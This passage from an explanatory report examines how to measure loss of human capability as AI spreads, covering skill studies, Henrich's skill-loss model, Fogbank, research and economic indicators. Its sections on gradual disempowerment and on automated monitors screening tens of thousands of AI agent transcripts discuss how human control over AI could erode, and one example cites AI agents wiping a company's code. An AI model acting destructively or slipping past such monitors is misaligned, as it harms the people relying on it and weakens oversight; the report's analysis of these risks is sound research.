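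Newer studies have found mixed results. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles first without AI, then with the option to request simulated AI help, and then without it again. Participants asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. But people who struggle are more likely to ask for help, which may explain some of the difference.

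The main contrary evidence comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and looks for patterns in their records that suggest AI use. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those linked to two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among newer users who reached the collegiate contest, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with better results without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* offers the explanation that contests that ban AI select for people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it. If so, AI-free exams could protect some unaided capability. However, the finding is about people who passed a demanding selection and may not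 apply to average office workers.

These studies cover tens to thousands of people, not whole economies. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that large datasets on everyday AI use contain millions of observations but no learning outcomes, while the experiments measure learning in at most about a thousand participants. Tutoring platforms can measure both AI use and learning because their designers built them to. Most workplaces have no comparable system, so there is little evidence on whether any country's unaided capability is rising or falling.

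### The gradual disempowerment argument

Directed output could shrink even if everyone kept their skills. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over their civilization without any AI system seizing power or any sudden jump in what AI can do. Their argument has six steps:

1. People depend on large systems, such as economies, cultures and states, which for now broadly give them what they want.
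2. People keep these systems responsive partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. The systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Problems in one system make the others worse. A company can turn economic power into favourable laws, for example, and then use the laws to gain more economic power.
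6. If the systems drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually struggle even to survive.

A government funded by taxes on wages needs its people to be productive and reasonably cooperative. If its revenue came from taxes on AI companies instead, it would need them less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Sharing out the AI profits would protect people's incomes, but it would also make them dependent on a state that no longer relied on their work for revenue.

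Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In the relative case, people may grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent, which they would count as an existential catastrophe.

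The argument depends most on its third step, which history doesn't settle. Norway has remained a responsive democracy despite large oil revenues, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. Pensioners in many countries have considerable political influence although they no longer work. Both cases suggest that votes and legal rights can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. Kulveit and colleagues reasonably reply that the officials, police and soldiers who uphold those rights are still human and can refuse an order. AI could replace them too. No state has ever run without people in these roles, so there is no precedent for what would happen to everyone else's rights.

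Kulveit and colleagues also describe what they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and individuals stop investing in an ability because they expect AI to take it over. A student who thinks AI will read medical scans within ten years has less reason to spend years learning to read them. Unaided capability could therefore fall before AI can replace it, or even if AI never can.

To detect disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each of the three systems.

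| System | Proposed measures | Existing measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share of GDP; share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; unsupervised spending by AI; how wealth divides between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Long series for labour's share; company data on how people use AI, as a rough proxy for delegation |
| Culture | Share of popular content made mainly by people; number and depth of human–AI relationships; changes in how culture spreads; AI's ability to persuade and to move people emotionally | Separate studies of some parts, but no agreed series |
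| Politics | Complexity of legislation; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security; how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes | Some work on legal complexity and democracy in general, but no agreed measure of influence lost to AI |

Labour's share of GDP is the only proposed measure for which Kulveit and colleagues give a figure. In the United States it has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, so it shows no sign of the process so far. A sign may also come late, because in a simplified model they present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete. Labour's share also measures who gets paid, so it can miss a loss of control over decisions, as when an engineer earns a good salary for approving designs that she can't check.

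The closest data on delegation come from AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that 43% of the use of Anthropic's Claude models was automation, in which the AI performs a task directly, and 57% was augmentation, in which it works with the user. In January, Anthropic (2026) added an estimate of how much autonomy users give Claude, which it makes by asking Claude about anonymised transcripts. Claude's users are not a representative sample of the economy, and the transcripts don't show what happened to the output afterwards, so users may have carefully checked work that was counted as automation.

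### Delegation inside an AI company

Anthropic has also measured how much of its own research it delegates to AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human in the loop. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

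Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, which may be better than asking staff for their impressions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. But Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give embedded evaluators access comparable to its employees', so outsiders may eventually be able to check the figure.

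Even a perfectly accurate index wouldn't show that Anthropic's researchers had lost any skill. Suppose they kept doing all their previous work, and Claude led additional projects equal to 35% of it. Claude would then lead 26% of the total (0.35 ÷ 1.35). Researchers may also delegate tasks they could easily do themselves. To find out whether they had lost skill, Anthropic would have to run a withdrawal test, for example by asking some teams to work without Claude for a month and comparing the results with similar work from before they relied on it.

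Other figures from Anthropic are more relevant to directed output. By June 2026, human review of code had become a bottleneck at the company because Claude was writing so much of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on its main internal platform, Mint reports. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person. People could still direct the agents this way, as a manager can direct a large organisation without reading every memo, but their direction would depend on the monitors selecting the right 50 cases. If the monitors miss a serious mistake, people may have chosen the aim of the work without effectively directing it.

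### Why AI might differ from a calculator

If every useful tool erodes some unaided skill, a fall in unaided capability may be an ordinary side effect of progress. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a king objects to the invention of writing because it will make people forgetful. Few people today can recite an epic poem from memory, and calculators have left many adults unsure how to do long division, yet civilization can do far more than it could before writing or calculators.

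This objection is right about most skills. Losing a skill becomes dangerous when the tool that replaced it could fail everywhere at once and people couldn't relearn the skill before they needed it. Calculators meet neither condition. They are separate devices, so no single fault could disable them all, and an adult with a textbook could relearn long division in a few weeks. Satellite navigation is a harder case, because a severe solar storm could disrupt it over a large area. Most drivers could learn to read a map in an afternoon, but a ship's crew in a crowded strait might not have time to learn to navigate without satellites.

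AI could fail more widely than calculators because many organisations use the same few models through a handful of companies. A software fault, a cyberattack, a government order or the discovery of a dangerous flaw could take one model away from all its users on the same day. Losing all AI at once would take much more, because rival companies run separate systems and some models can be downloaded and run on users' own computers. A long power failure or a serious flaw shared by many models might cause it. An organisation can protect itself against losing one supplier by keeping a second, but this doesn't help much if both models make the same mistakes.

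How quickly people can relearn a skill varies much more. In the illustration above, suppose AI disappears after ten years and each engineer can complete one more study a year with each year of practice. The engineers would complete 3,600 studies in the first year, 4,200 in the second and 4,800 in the third, leaving them 2,400 essential studies behind. They would pass the minimum of 5,000 a year only in the fourth. The grid might survive that if its existing equipment held up, but a control-room operator who had forgotten how to restart a dead network would have only hours to relearn. Relearning also takes longer if the people who could have taught the skill have died or retired, taking their tacit knowledge with them.

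Kulveit and colleagues also note that a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves people to understand when and how to apply it, whereas AI increasingly does both. Someone who has forgotten long division still knows what division is for and can usually tell when an answer is absurd. A programmer who has never had to find out why code fails has less of this understanding, and Shen and Tamkin's AI users did worst at debugging. For most tasks, the tool is useful enough to justify this loss. Regular practice without AI makes more sense for restarting a power grid or running an emergency ward, where nobody would have time to learn the necessary skills after the AI failed.

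## Scientific and technical knowledge

Tacit knowledge is the part of a skill that people pass on through practice and personal contact and can't fully write down. A manual for a blast furnace can list temperatures and ingredients, but an experienced operator can also recognise when a furnace is about to go wrong, and may never have put that skill into words. A society can therefore lose a technique that its libraries still describe, if the last people who can do the work retire without training successors.

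### How a group can lose a skill

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich built a mathematical model in which a group can lose a skill even though everyone tries to learn from the best. Suppose a group has N net-makers of varying skill. In the next generation, N learners all try to copy the best one. Most end up worse than their teacher, while a few end up better through luck or experiment. Average skill rises only if the teacher was far enough above the old average to make up for what the learners lose in copying.

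Henrich starts from the Price equation, which divides a change in a population's average into the effect of whom people copy and the effect of how accurately they copy. When everyone copies the best person, whose skill is $z_h$, the change in average skill is

$$\Delta\bar z = (z_h - \bar z) + \Delta z_h$$

where $\Delta z_h$ is the average difference between the learners and the person they copied. Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. If the curve peaks at $a$ and has spread $\beta$, its mean is $a + 0.577\beta$, and the best of $N$ people has an expected skill of $a + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$. The first term is therefore $\beta \ln N$. The learners' results follow a curve with the same spread that peaks at a distance $\alpha$ below the teacher's skill, so the second term is $-\alpha + 0.577\beta$. Adding the two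 gives

$$\Delta\bar z = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Here α is the copying loss, which is large for skills that are hard to pick up by imitation. β is the variation among learners. More variation helps because it makes it likelier that somebody will surpass the teacher, and having more learners helps for the same reason. Setting the change to zero gives the critical population, below which average skill declines:

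$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

The table applies the formula to three skills of increasing difficulty. The last two columns show how much the average changes per generation, in units of β.

| α/β | Critical population | Change with 5,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +4.09 | +2.26 |
| 7 | 616 | +2.09 | +0.26 |
| 9 | 4,550 | +0.09 | −1.74 |

If the group shrinks from 5,000 learners to 800, it keeps improving at the two easier skills, though more slowly, and gets steadily worse at the hardest one. Reinvention doesn't necessarily help, because a gifted individual may rediscover the lost technique, but the next generation copies it imperfectly and has too few learners for one of them to match that individual's skill.

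N is the number of people who learn a particular skill from one another, and it may be far smaller than the population. If only 30 people in the world practise some industrial process, then under the model they can sustain it only if α/β is below about 4. Modern societies can maintain skills in such small groups partly because textbooks, measuring instruments and long apprenticeships reduce copying loss.

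AI could change all three quantities. A good AI tutor might reduce copying loss, and for a skill with α/β = 7, a 20% fall in α would cut the critical population from 616 to about 150. But if learners all took the same advice from a few AI models, they might vary less, and a 20% fall in β would raise the critical population to about 3,500. N would fall if fewer people learned the skill at all. A headcount can also be misleading. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* finds that, in the models it examines, the effective number of people can be much lower than the actual number when many learn from one source. The figures here are only illustrative, because α and β would be very hard to measure for a modern profession.

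### The Tasmanian evidence

Henrich developed the model to explain Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs and fishing nets. At one site, Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools meanwhile became somewhat finer, which fits the model's prediction that a group can lose hard skills while improving at easy ones.

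Henrich estimates that a given craft had about 800 potential learners. He starts from an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants at European contact, leaves out children and older people, and assumes that men and women practised different crafts. He also argues that climate can't explain the simple toolkit, because people in the equally harsh Tierra del Fuego used bows, nets and sewn clothing. They had kept in contact with larger groups to their north.

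In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject both Henrich's model and its application to Tasmania. They cite studies suggesting that people in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. In their simulations, population size has no effect on skill if people learn only from a parent, or if they copy what most others do. Henrich had shown that combining learning from parents with learning from the best practitioner leaves the critical population unchanged, but that result still requires some people to seek out the best practitioner. Vaesen and colleagues also point out that people who are losing a skill can practise more.

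Their archaeological objection seems even more damaging. Bone points are the only type of artefact that the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something abrasive. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and bark canoes, which were harder to make. Henrich acknowledges that the Tasmanians may never have had many of the other items on his list. He replies that never developing such useful tools would be just as puzzling, but why people never develop a tool is a different question from how they lose a skill.

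Studies of other societies have had mixed results. Mark Collard, one of the critics, had earlier found with Ruttle and other colleagues that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits across 40 farming and herding groups (*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, 2013). But Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two found the predicted effect. The result may also depend on the definition of complexity. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes found that population matters much less when complexity means how strongly a technology's parts depend on one another (*Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, 2014).

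Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that a shrinking population loses its most complex technology. The model still shows how a skill can disappear gradually without any disaster, but its critical population sizes shouldn't be used as forecasts. Vaesen and colleagues also suggest another way modern technology might be fragile. Specialists can master harder skills than generalists because they practise more, so a society that divides its work finely can do more but relies on fewer people for each task.

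### Nuclear weapons and Fogbank

Nuclear weapons are a good test of how far documents can preserve a technology, since governments have had strong reasons to keep the knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the historical record and designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial to weapons design. They argued that if design stopped and no new generation learned from existing designers, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense have been "uninvented". A later programme would have to reinvent part of the technology.

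The physicists who built the first bombs underestimated this kind of knowledge. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many for engineering tasks that the physicists hadn't expected to be difficult. Future designers would know that a bomb is possible, which the first designers did not, so reinvention would probably be easier than invention. Many people would welcome losing the ability to build nuclear weapons, but the ability to produce vaccines could be lost in the same way.

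The United States accidentally came close to losing for good the ability to make Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76 warheads on its submarine-launched missiles. It made Fogbank in the 1980s and later closed the production facility. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided to make the material again, but by then it had lost the necessary knowledge. Congress's auditor, quoted by Fox News, found that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left. Staff had to reconstruct the process from historical records, and the agency had to build a new facility, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

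Engineers had a tentative process by March 2007, but the material had problems in the final tests. NNSA made the project a major priority that September, and that effort failed too. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* reports that finding a workable method took another year and another $69 million. The Navy received its first refurbished warhead seven months later, nearly a decade after the programme began. A 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal traced the problems to an impurity that the finished material needed but the modern process removed. The original workers hadn't known it mattered, so they couldn't have told anyone to keep it.

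NNSA, in answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, described the difficulties as normal for a new production line and said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, a campaign group's comment on the Los Alamos article, argues that the agency only needed to give the work some priority. That may be true, but the agency had money, surviving records and a functioning industrial economy. A society that had lost several techniques at once might have none of these.

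Better records would have helped. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) cites the production records of the closed Rocky Flats weapons plant as an example of old data that still support new work. Even so, the most direct warning sign at NNSA would have been the number of employees who had ever made Fogbank. Output figures couldn't have revealed the problem while nobody needed any Fogbank.

### Researchers, replication and research productivity

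The simplest indicator of scientific capacity is the number of trained researchers. It would show a sudden loss, such as the expulsion of scientists from Germany after 1933. But a national total can rise while a speciality disappears, and the total doesn't distinguish researchers who can run an experiment from those who can only ask an AI system to do it. Counts by technique and age would be more useful, because they could show that most of the people who know a method are about to retire.

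Replication, in which scientists repeat a study to see whether they get the same result, comes closer to testing what people can do. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published its attempts to replicate 100 studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. A low replication rate can mean that the people repeating the work lack the skill, but it can also mean that the original findings were wrong. Many of these findings may have been flukes or exaggerations, so the result doesn't show that psychologists had become less capable.

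Measuring skill requires repeating experiments whose results are already well established. The early Fogbank batches were in effect failed replications of a process known to work, so the failures were clear evidence of missing know-how. Laboratories could run a similar test deliberately by asking new teams every few years to carry out a fixed set of established procedures without AI.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology or economy divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy, research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5% a year.

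The 41-fold change does not show an equal loss of scientific capability, because researchers may have solved the easier problems first. Chip density kept doubling over most of that period because companies hired more people. The measure does show a vulnerability, though, because if each advance needs more researchers than the one before, a constant number of equally skilled researchers will produce slower growth.

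AI makes research productivity harder to interpret. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. A laboratory's spending on computing for AI agents would therefore count as hiring researchers, even if the laboratory had dismissed half its staff. Measuring productivity per human researcher instead would make it appear to rise sharply as AI took over more of the work.

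### The disruption index

The disruption index, or CD index, uses citations to estimate whether a paper replaces earlier work or builds on it. For each paper, one looks at the later papers that cite it or any of the works in its reference list, usually within five years. If $n_i$ of them cite the paper but none of its references, $n_j$ cite both, and $n_k$ cite only the references, the index is

$$CD = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

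The CD index runs from −1 to 1. Suppose 60 later papers cite a new method without its predecessors, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only the predecessors. The index is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4, which suggests that the method has made some of the older work unnecessary.

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by 92% to 100%, depending on the field. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed fairly constant, so even by this measure scientists were still producing breakthroughs.

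*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst et al., 2024) attributes the decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing those references, so $n_j$ and $n_k$ are both zero. The index is then 1, the highest possible score, as long as the paper has been cited. Most of these papers do have references, but the database failed to record them. Such entries became less common over time, which pulled the average down. A plotting error had hidden them from the published charts of the index's distribution, although they remained in the averages.

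In a hypothetical dataset, 30% of papers have no recorded references and so score 1, while the rest average 0.02, which gives an overall average of 0.314. If better record-keeping reduces the 30% to 3%, the average falls to 0.049, a drop of 84% with no change in the science. Holst and colleagues also found that the decline appears even when the citations are random, provided that the faulty entries remain.

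Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains after they exclude papers without references. They may be right, but the original estimates of a decline of more than 90% no longer look reliable. Citation habits also affect the index. Longer reference lists make it more likely that a later paper will cite one of the references, which tends to lower the score. An AI writing assistant that routinely suggested the standard works on a topic could have the same effect. It seems unwise to treat this index as evidence of capability loss unless other indicators also suggest a loss.

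### AI and the range of research topics

AI can help individual scientists while narrowing what scientists study as a group. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. It identified 310,957 (0.75%), and its classifications agreed well with expert judgements. Most of the period came before today's chatbots, so the results mainly concern older machine-learning methods.

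Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. AI users who went on to lead a research project did so 1.37 years sooner than non-users. These differences may partly reflect which scientists choose to use AI. The advantage persisted when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

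To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used another language model to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of this space than samples of non-AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, so there was less sign of a connected new field forming around the AI work. The availability of data seems to explain much of the pattern, since AI is easiest to use where large datasets already exist.

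The 4.63% figure compares two groups of papers, not science before and after AI. Adding AI papers to the rest of science can't by itself narrow the range of topics that science covers. That range shrinks only if AI draws researchers away from other subjects, which is plausible given the career rewards, but the comparison doesn't measure that shift. A 4.63% reduction in this abstract space also doesn't mean that scientists abandoned 4.63% of topics.

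A small average change could still hide a serious loss in a few specialities. If researchers leave a field with little data, too few experts may remain to train successors, even while the total number of scientific papers grows. Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers had on average 1.99 junior scientists, people who hadn't yet led a project, compared with 2.89 on other papers. The difference in established scientists was much smaller, with 3.58 on AI papers and 4.01 on others. Teams might be smaller because the same people are spread over more projects. But if laboratories take on fewer beginners because AI does the routine analysis, they may have fewer experienced researchers twenty years later. The experiments on programmers suggest that the beginners who remain may also learn less if they leave too much of the work to AI.

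Studies like that of Hao and colleagues, which compare scientists who use AI with those who don't, will become harder to repeat. Their method misses AI use that isn't mentioned in a paper's title or abstract, and once nearly all scientists use AI, there will be no comparable group of non-users.

### Papers and proofs written by AI

Suppose an AI company publishes 700 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Some come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The rest haven't been checked this way and could contain errors.

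A mathematician who writes two papers a year would need 350 years to write 700. In the past, 700 more original proofs would have been reasonable evidence of mathematical skill, because people had to study the subject for years before they could write one. The AI's manuscripts might greatly increase what humanity knows, but their number would be almost no evidence of how many people could have found the proofs, or could find the next ones if the model became unavailable. The same problem affects any count of papers, patents or citations once AI can easily produce the underlying work.

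Formal checking solves part of the problem. A valid Lean proof is strong evidence that the formal statement is true, whether a person or an AI wrote it. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and decide whether the result is important. Proofs that no computer has checked quickly use up experts' time. At one working week per manuscript, a specialist would need about 15 years of full-time work to check all 700.

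The manuscripts could also increase human capability if mathematicians study them and learn new methods. The number of people who can explain a proof without AI and adapt its method to a related problem would be a better indicator than the number of proofs. Researchers could test this with a random sample of manuscripts and repeat the test every few years with younger mathematicians. Laboratory sciences and industry could list their most important techniques and record how many people have carried out each one in the past five years, and how many others those people are training. If the US nuclear weapons programme had kept such a list in the 1990s, its managers would have known that they were losing the ability to make Fogbank before they needed to make more.

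## Economic and industrial capacity

Output figures couldn't have shown that the United States had forgotten how to make Fogbank. The two standard measures of an economy have the same weakness on a larger scale. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year. Total factor productivity (TFP) is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

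### What GDP and productivity miss

If a flood destroys substations worth $2 billion and a country spends two years rebuilding them, the rebuilding adds to GDP. GDP doesn't subtract destroyed equipment, so the flood reduces it only through the production that stops while the power is off. Net domestic product subtracts ordinary wear and tear but not the destroyed substations, because national accountants record catastrophic losses in a separate account.

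AI accidents could cause the same problem. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of economic life. The value of AI would then depend on what remains after subtracting the costs of accidents, misuse and wider disruption. GDP doesn't subtract these costs. One of Jackson's examples is AI agents that wipe a company's code. If the company pays programmers to rewrite it, the new code counts as investment.

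A country can also keep output up by running down its stocks. GDP does adjust for goods that firms sell out of a warehouse, but it makes no such adjustment for skills that nobody passes on or for overdue maintenance. TFP can even improve as these stocks shrink. Economists usually calculate its growth as

$$g_A = g_Y - \alpha\, g_K - (1-\alpha)\, g_L$$

where $g_Y$, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, often about a third. Suppose a power company ends its apprenticeships, which cuts the hours its staff work by 10%, while its output and equipment stay the same. Its TFP rises by 6.7%. The company looks more efficient in the year it stops training anyone to replace its engineers. TFP can also mislead in the other direction. If a blackout stops production while firms keep their machines and go on paying their staff, measured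 TFP plunges although nobody has forgotten anything.

AI adds a third problem, because growth in its output can hide a decline in the rest of the economy. In a hypothetical economy, AI services start at 10% of output and grow by 25% a year, while the rest shrinks by 3% a year. After ten years, total output has grown by 60%, or an average of 4.8% a year, but non-AI output has shrunk by 26%. Reporting AI's share of GDP separately, as Kulveit and colleagues propose, would reveal this decline. GDP can also overstate a decline. If AI translates for $1 what used to cost $100, measured output may fall even though people get more translation. Bostrom's threshold of a halving of world GDP therefore works best for sudden disasters, in which most kinds of production fall together.

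### Physical indicators

Measuring output in tonnes and kilowatt-hours avoids some of these problems because the units don't depend on prices, and because a boom in one product can't offset a shortage of another.

| Indicator | Capability it reflects | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity delivered | Running almost everything else | Growing use by data centres could hide cuts to homes and factories |
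| Grain harvested | Feeding people | A good harvest may depend on fertilizer bought earlier |
| Steel produced | Heavy industry and construction | Output may fall because builders use less steel per building |
| Essential medicines produced | Treating common diseases | Many brands may depend on one factory for an ingredient |
| Advanced chips produced | The most demanding kinds of manufacturing | Output can be at a record high while only a few plants can make them |
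| Time to replace a large transformer | Repairing the grid | The usual delay applies to a few orders at a time |

Of these indicators, only the transformer delay measures the ability to repair rather than output. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023), a study of harvests after a global power failure, puts the wait for a large transformer at 12 to 24 months, since these are often highly customised. But that is the wait for an ordinary order. If the world's factories could build 1,000 a year and a disaster destroyed 5,000, the last replacement would arrive after about five years, even if every factory still had power. A better indicator would compare annual manufacturing capacity, plus spares, with the number of transformers that one event could destroy.

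### Inferring know-how from exports

A modern economy makes too many products to track each one, so the Economic Complexity Index (ECI) condenses trade data into one number per country. *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Hausmann, 2009) reasons that a country can make a product only if it has the capabilities that product requires. Nobody can observe a country's full set of capabilities directly, but customs records show which products it exports. A country that exports many products probably has many capabilities, and a product that few countries export probably requires many.

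The first step is to make a table of ones and zeros. A country normally gets a 1 for a product if the product's share of the country's exports is at least as large as its share of world exports. The table below covers five imaginary countries. A product's ubiquity is the number of countries that export it.

| Country | Medical scanners | Machine tools | Clothing | Timber | Products exported | Average ubiquity | ECI |
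|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.21 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.09 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.0 | −0.13 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | −1.08 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | −1.08 |
| **Ubiquity** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | | | |

B and C each export two products, so a simple count can't separate them. But B's products are rarer, with an average ubiquity of 2.5 against 3 for C's. We can then score each product by how many kinds of product its exporters sell on average. Machine tools score 2.5 and timber only 1.33, which suggests that machine tools require more know-how. Averaging these scores across each country's products gives 2.42 for B and 1.83 for C.

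Hidalgo and Hausmann call this back-and-forth averaging the method of reflections. Let $M_{cp}$ be the entry for country $c$ and product $p$, $k_c$ the number of products the country exports and $u_p$ the product's ubiquity. The country's score $x_c$ starts at $k_c$ and the product's score $y_p$ starts at $u_p$. In round $n$ they become

$$x_c(n) = \sum_p \frac{M_{cp}}{k_c}\, y_p(n-1), \qquad y_p(n) = \sum_c \frac{M_{cp}}{u_p}\, x_c(n-1)$$

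After many rounds the countries' scores become almost identical. *Measuring economic complexity of countries and products* (2015) points out that the remaining differences can become too small for a computer to represent accurately. The usual solution is to skip the rounds and calculate the pattern of differences directly. This pattern is the eigenvector for the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix

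$$W_{bc} = \sum_p \frac{M_{bp}\,M_{cp}}{k_b\,u_p}$$

which measures how much the exports of countries $b$ and $c$ overlap and gives rare products more weight. Rescaling the eigenvector to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one gives the last column of the table. B ends up close to A, and C well below both.

Some evidence suggests that the index reflects real know-how. Hidalgo and Hausmann found that complexity correlates with income, and that countries poorer than their complexity would suggest tend to grow faster afterwards. A country's existing complexity also helped predict which kinds of products it would develop next. None of these findings directly tests what a country could make in an emergency. *Measuring economic complexity of countries and products* also notes conceptual and mathematical problems with the method.

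The standard economic complexity index uses exports of goods, so it excludes goods a country makes only for itself and services such as engineering, finance and software. *The Impact of Services on Economic Complexity* (2016) adds services to the calculation, and *The Software Complexity of Nations* (2024) applies the approach to software. The standard index may also credit a country with exporting phones that it only assembles from imported chips. Export data would not show whether a factory's staff could run it without AI.

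The ECI's most serious limitation is that it compares countries with one another and can't measure the world as a whole. If every country's exports of every product halved, the proportions would stay the same, and so would every score. If country A lost the ability to make scanners, nobody in this imaginary world could make one, and that column would disappear from the table. A and B would then tie, and the average score would still be zero. The ECI can help show which country has fallen behind, but for a global loss it would be better to use the table to count how many products anyone can make and how many countries can make each one.

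### Concentration

Country A scores high partly because it is the only exporter of scanners. This is also a weakness for the world, because one disaster in country A could leave nobody able to make them. A real example is ASML, a Dutch company that has long been the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips.

A common way to measure concentration is to square each supplier's share of output, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. The result is the effective number of suppliers. An industry with ten suppliers that each produce 10% of output has an effective number of 10. If one supplier produces 91% and the other nine produce 1% each, the effective number is only 1.2. The two industries may produce the same amount at the same price, but losing the largest supplier would remove 10% of output in the first and 91% in the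 second.

The harm from losing a plant depends on its share of supply, how long it takes to replace, and how much stock is held. Suppose one factory makes 80% of the world's supply of a medicine, rebuilding it would take 24 months, and hospitals and wholesalers hold enough for six months of normal use. Losing the factory would remove 0.8 × 24, or 19.2, months' worth of the medicine. The stock would replace six months' worth, and patients would go without the other 13.2 unless other factories expanded production. If rebuilding took only seven months, the loss would be 5.6 months' worth, which the stock would cover.

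Concentration often has a good reason. Large plants can be cheaper to run, and specialists get better through practice, so breaking up every dominant supplier would reduce what the economy can do. Concentration can also be hard to spot. Ten drug companies that buy the same ingredient from one factory are effectively a single supplier, and ten power companies that use the same AI model for dispatch similarly share a dependence on that model.

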